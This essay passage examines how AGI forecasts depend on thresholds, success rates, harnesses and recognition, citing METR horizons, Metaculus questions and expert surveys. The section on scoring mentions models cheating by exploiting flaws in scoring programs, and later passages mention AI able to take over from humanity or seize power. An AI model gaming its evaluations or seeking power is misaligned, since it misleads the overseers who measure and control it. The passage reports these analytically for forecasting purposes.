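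A single date also doesn't show how divided the respondents were. For all occupations, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fell into two large groups, one near zero and one near certainty. Few respondents therefore gave a probability close to the combined forecast of about 50%.

Changes between editions of the survey are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, since the wording stays almost the same. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. But the latest answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and only 10% of the invited researchers replied. By its own account, the survey also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies.

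### Tests on a forecasting site

Two Metaculus questions about general AI use much more detailed criteria. The easier one requires a single "weakly general" system to pass a text-only Turing test, solve at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas, score in the top quarter on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems.

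In late July 2026, forecasters on the site put the first at August 2028 and the second at October 2032. Both questions require a system to meet every condition on a list. Current AI systems are far better at mathematics than the SAT requires, so the earlier date probably depends on the other requirements and on whether anyone tests one system on all of them. For the harder question, a delay in robotics could postpone the date by years, but we would learn little from that delay about AI's effect on science or office work.

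Forecasts are harder to compare when forecasters choose their own thresholds. According to Ord's essay for the research group Forethought, Epoch AI's co-founder Ege Erdil has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Some of that 13-year gap could come from the different definitions. A shared definition shows how much forecasters disagree about AI itself. In 2023, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra all forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still very different.

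### How measurement moves the crossing

A threshold can also depend on how somebody runs the test. METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. Suppose that every minute of a task brings the same chance of a fatal mistake. If a model has a 50% horizon of H, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/H), and its 80% horizon is

H · log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32H

Requiring 80% success makes the horizon about three times shorter. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who sets that requirement must wait six or seven months longer for the same task length. A forecaster who requires 99% must wait two years longer.

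The required success rate can change which models count as having crossed a threshold. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a factor of nearly 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. It would therefore have crossed a threshold of 30 minutes at 80% success, while Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen short despite being well ahead on the 50% horizon, METR's main measure.

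Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on how we score cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 45% if we count cheating as failure, 60% if we count it as success and 53% if we leave those tasks out, so it passes a 50% threshold under the last two rules but not the first. In June 2026, METR obtained three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

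Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know what work a model can do for an employer. But it could understate the danger, because a model that finds unexpected ways around its instructions may have the ability that worries people.

The software around a model can matter even more. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software. The foundation also tested it that day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory, and it scored 99.9%. A forecast that AI would reach 90% by that date was right only if the second result counted. The lower score is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is closer to what Astra can do for a user who has the same features.

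### Crossing, recognition and wide effect

The threshold may be crossed before people agree that it has been, and widespread effects on society may come even later. These three dates can be years apart, and forecasters often give one when the listener wants another.

For some thresholds, such as the automated coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody can observe the crossing directly. No company is likely to have to choose between its human software engineers and its AI coding tools, so observers will have to infer from other evidence which it would choose.

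The recorded date of a crossing can also depend on when an institution confirms it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Three years later, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts. If a leading journal eventually accepts one of those results, AI will have crossed that threshold by October 2026, but a forecaster who waits for the journal's decision will record a later date.

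Some forecasting questions are explicitly about whether people will recognize that a threshold has been crossed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, what share of the panelists will say in 2030 that AI has followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, but changed the wording after the blogger titotal criticized it, according to comments on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

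The difference matters because experts with very different beliefs can give the same expected share of 23%. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, which rules out a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Given an expected share of 23%, the chance that at least half the panel chooses it can be anything from 0 to 46%.

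The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a similar question from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. For someone with exactly those beliefs, the overall probability reaches 50% only after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

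People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22% thought it had, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, which attributes the poll to Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but people given the same definition can evidently still disagree about whether a system meets it. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

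People's beliefs about AI's wide effects can differ sharply from their beliefs about its capability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's survey of its own staff and US adults. It found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make such a discovery, and more than half expected it to be able to do that much of their work.

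In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. This result from Sacher and colleagues is some evidence that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to work there.

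A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 survey summary objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed machines doing all tasks or all occupations. An AI could be dangerous without being a better surgeon or salesperson than every human. The forecast date for AI doing "every task" could therefore be too late to be useful to a forecaster concerned with catastrophe.

### Whether transformative AI has a date at all

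One could object that transformative AI has no single date, so forecasting a hitting time gives false precision to a gradual process. Societies change over years, in some places before others, and historians still don't agree on when the industrial revolution began.

Ord accepts that AGI is a vague term but argues that forecasts of it can still be useful. In his essay for Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. The mist thickens gradually, so hikers climbing into the cloud can't say at which step they entered it, but they were still right to plan for it and bring ropes for the part with poor visibility. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is similarly useful from far away and much less useful at the edge, where he thinks AI may already be.

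More precise definitions of the threshold would barely improve a forecast made long in advance, but they become important as the score approaches the threshold. In the running example, the score rises by 1 unit a year with a volatility of 1. If people disagree about whether the threshold lies at 8, 12 or somewhere in between, and every value is equally likely, this disagreement contributes 12% of the variance of the crossing date when the score is 0 and 40% when the score reaches 8. The random movement of the score contributes the rest.

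Ord chooses a threshold that is useful for planning, the point at which AI changes civilisation so much that it disrupts plans still under way. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He joins these with "or", but his forecast requires both the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress. He calls the definition loose, and the difference is small if the changes would come at about the same time. If the two changes in his forecast were independent, with a mean wait of five years each, the average wait would be 2.5 years for the first to arrive and 7.5 years for both.

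Which definition of the threshold a planner needs depends on what would make the plan fail. Safety researchers who want to finish their work before AI could seize power need to forecast when AI will be able to do so, even if unemployment is still low then. A government reforming unemployment insurance needs to forecast when mass job losses will happen, which could be earlier or later. If any one of several changes would ruin a plan, its deadline is the date when the first of them happens.
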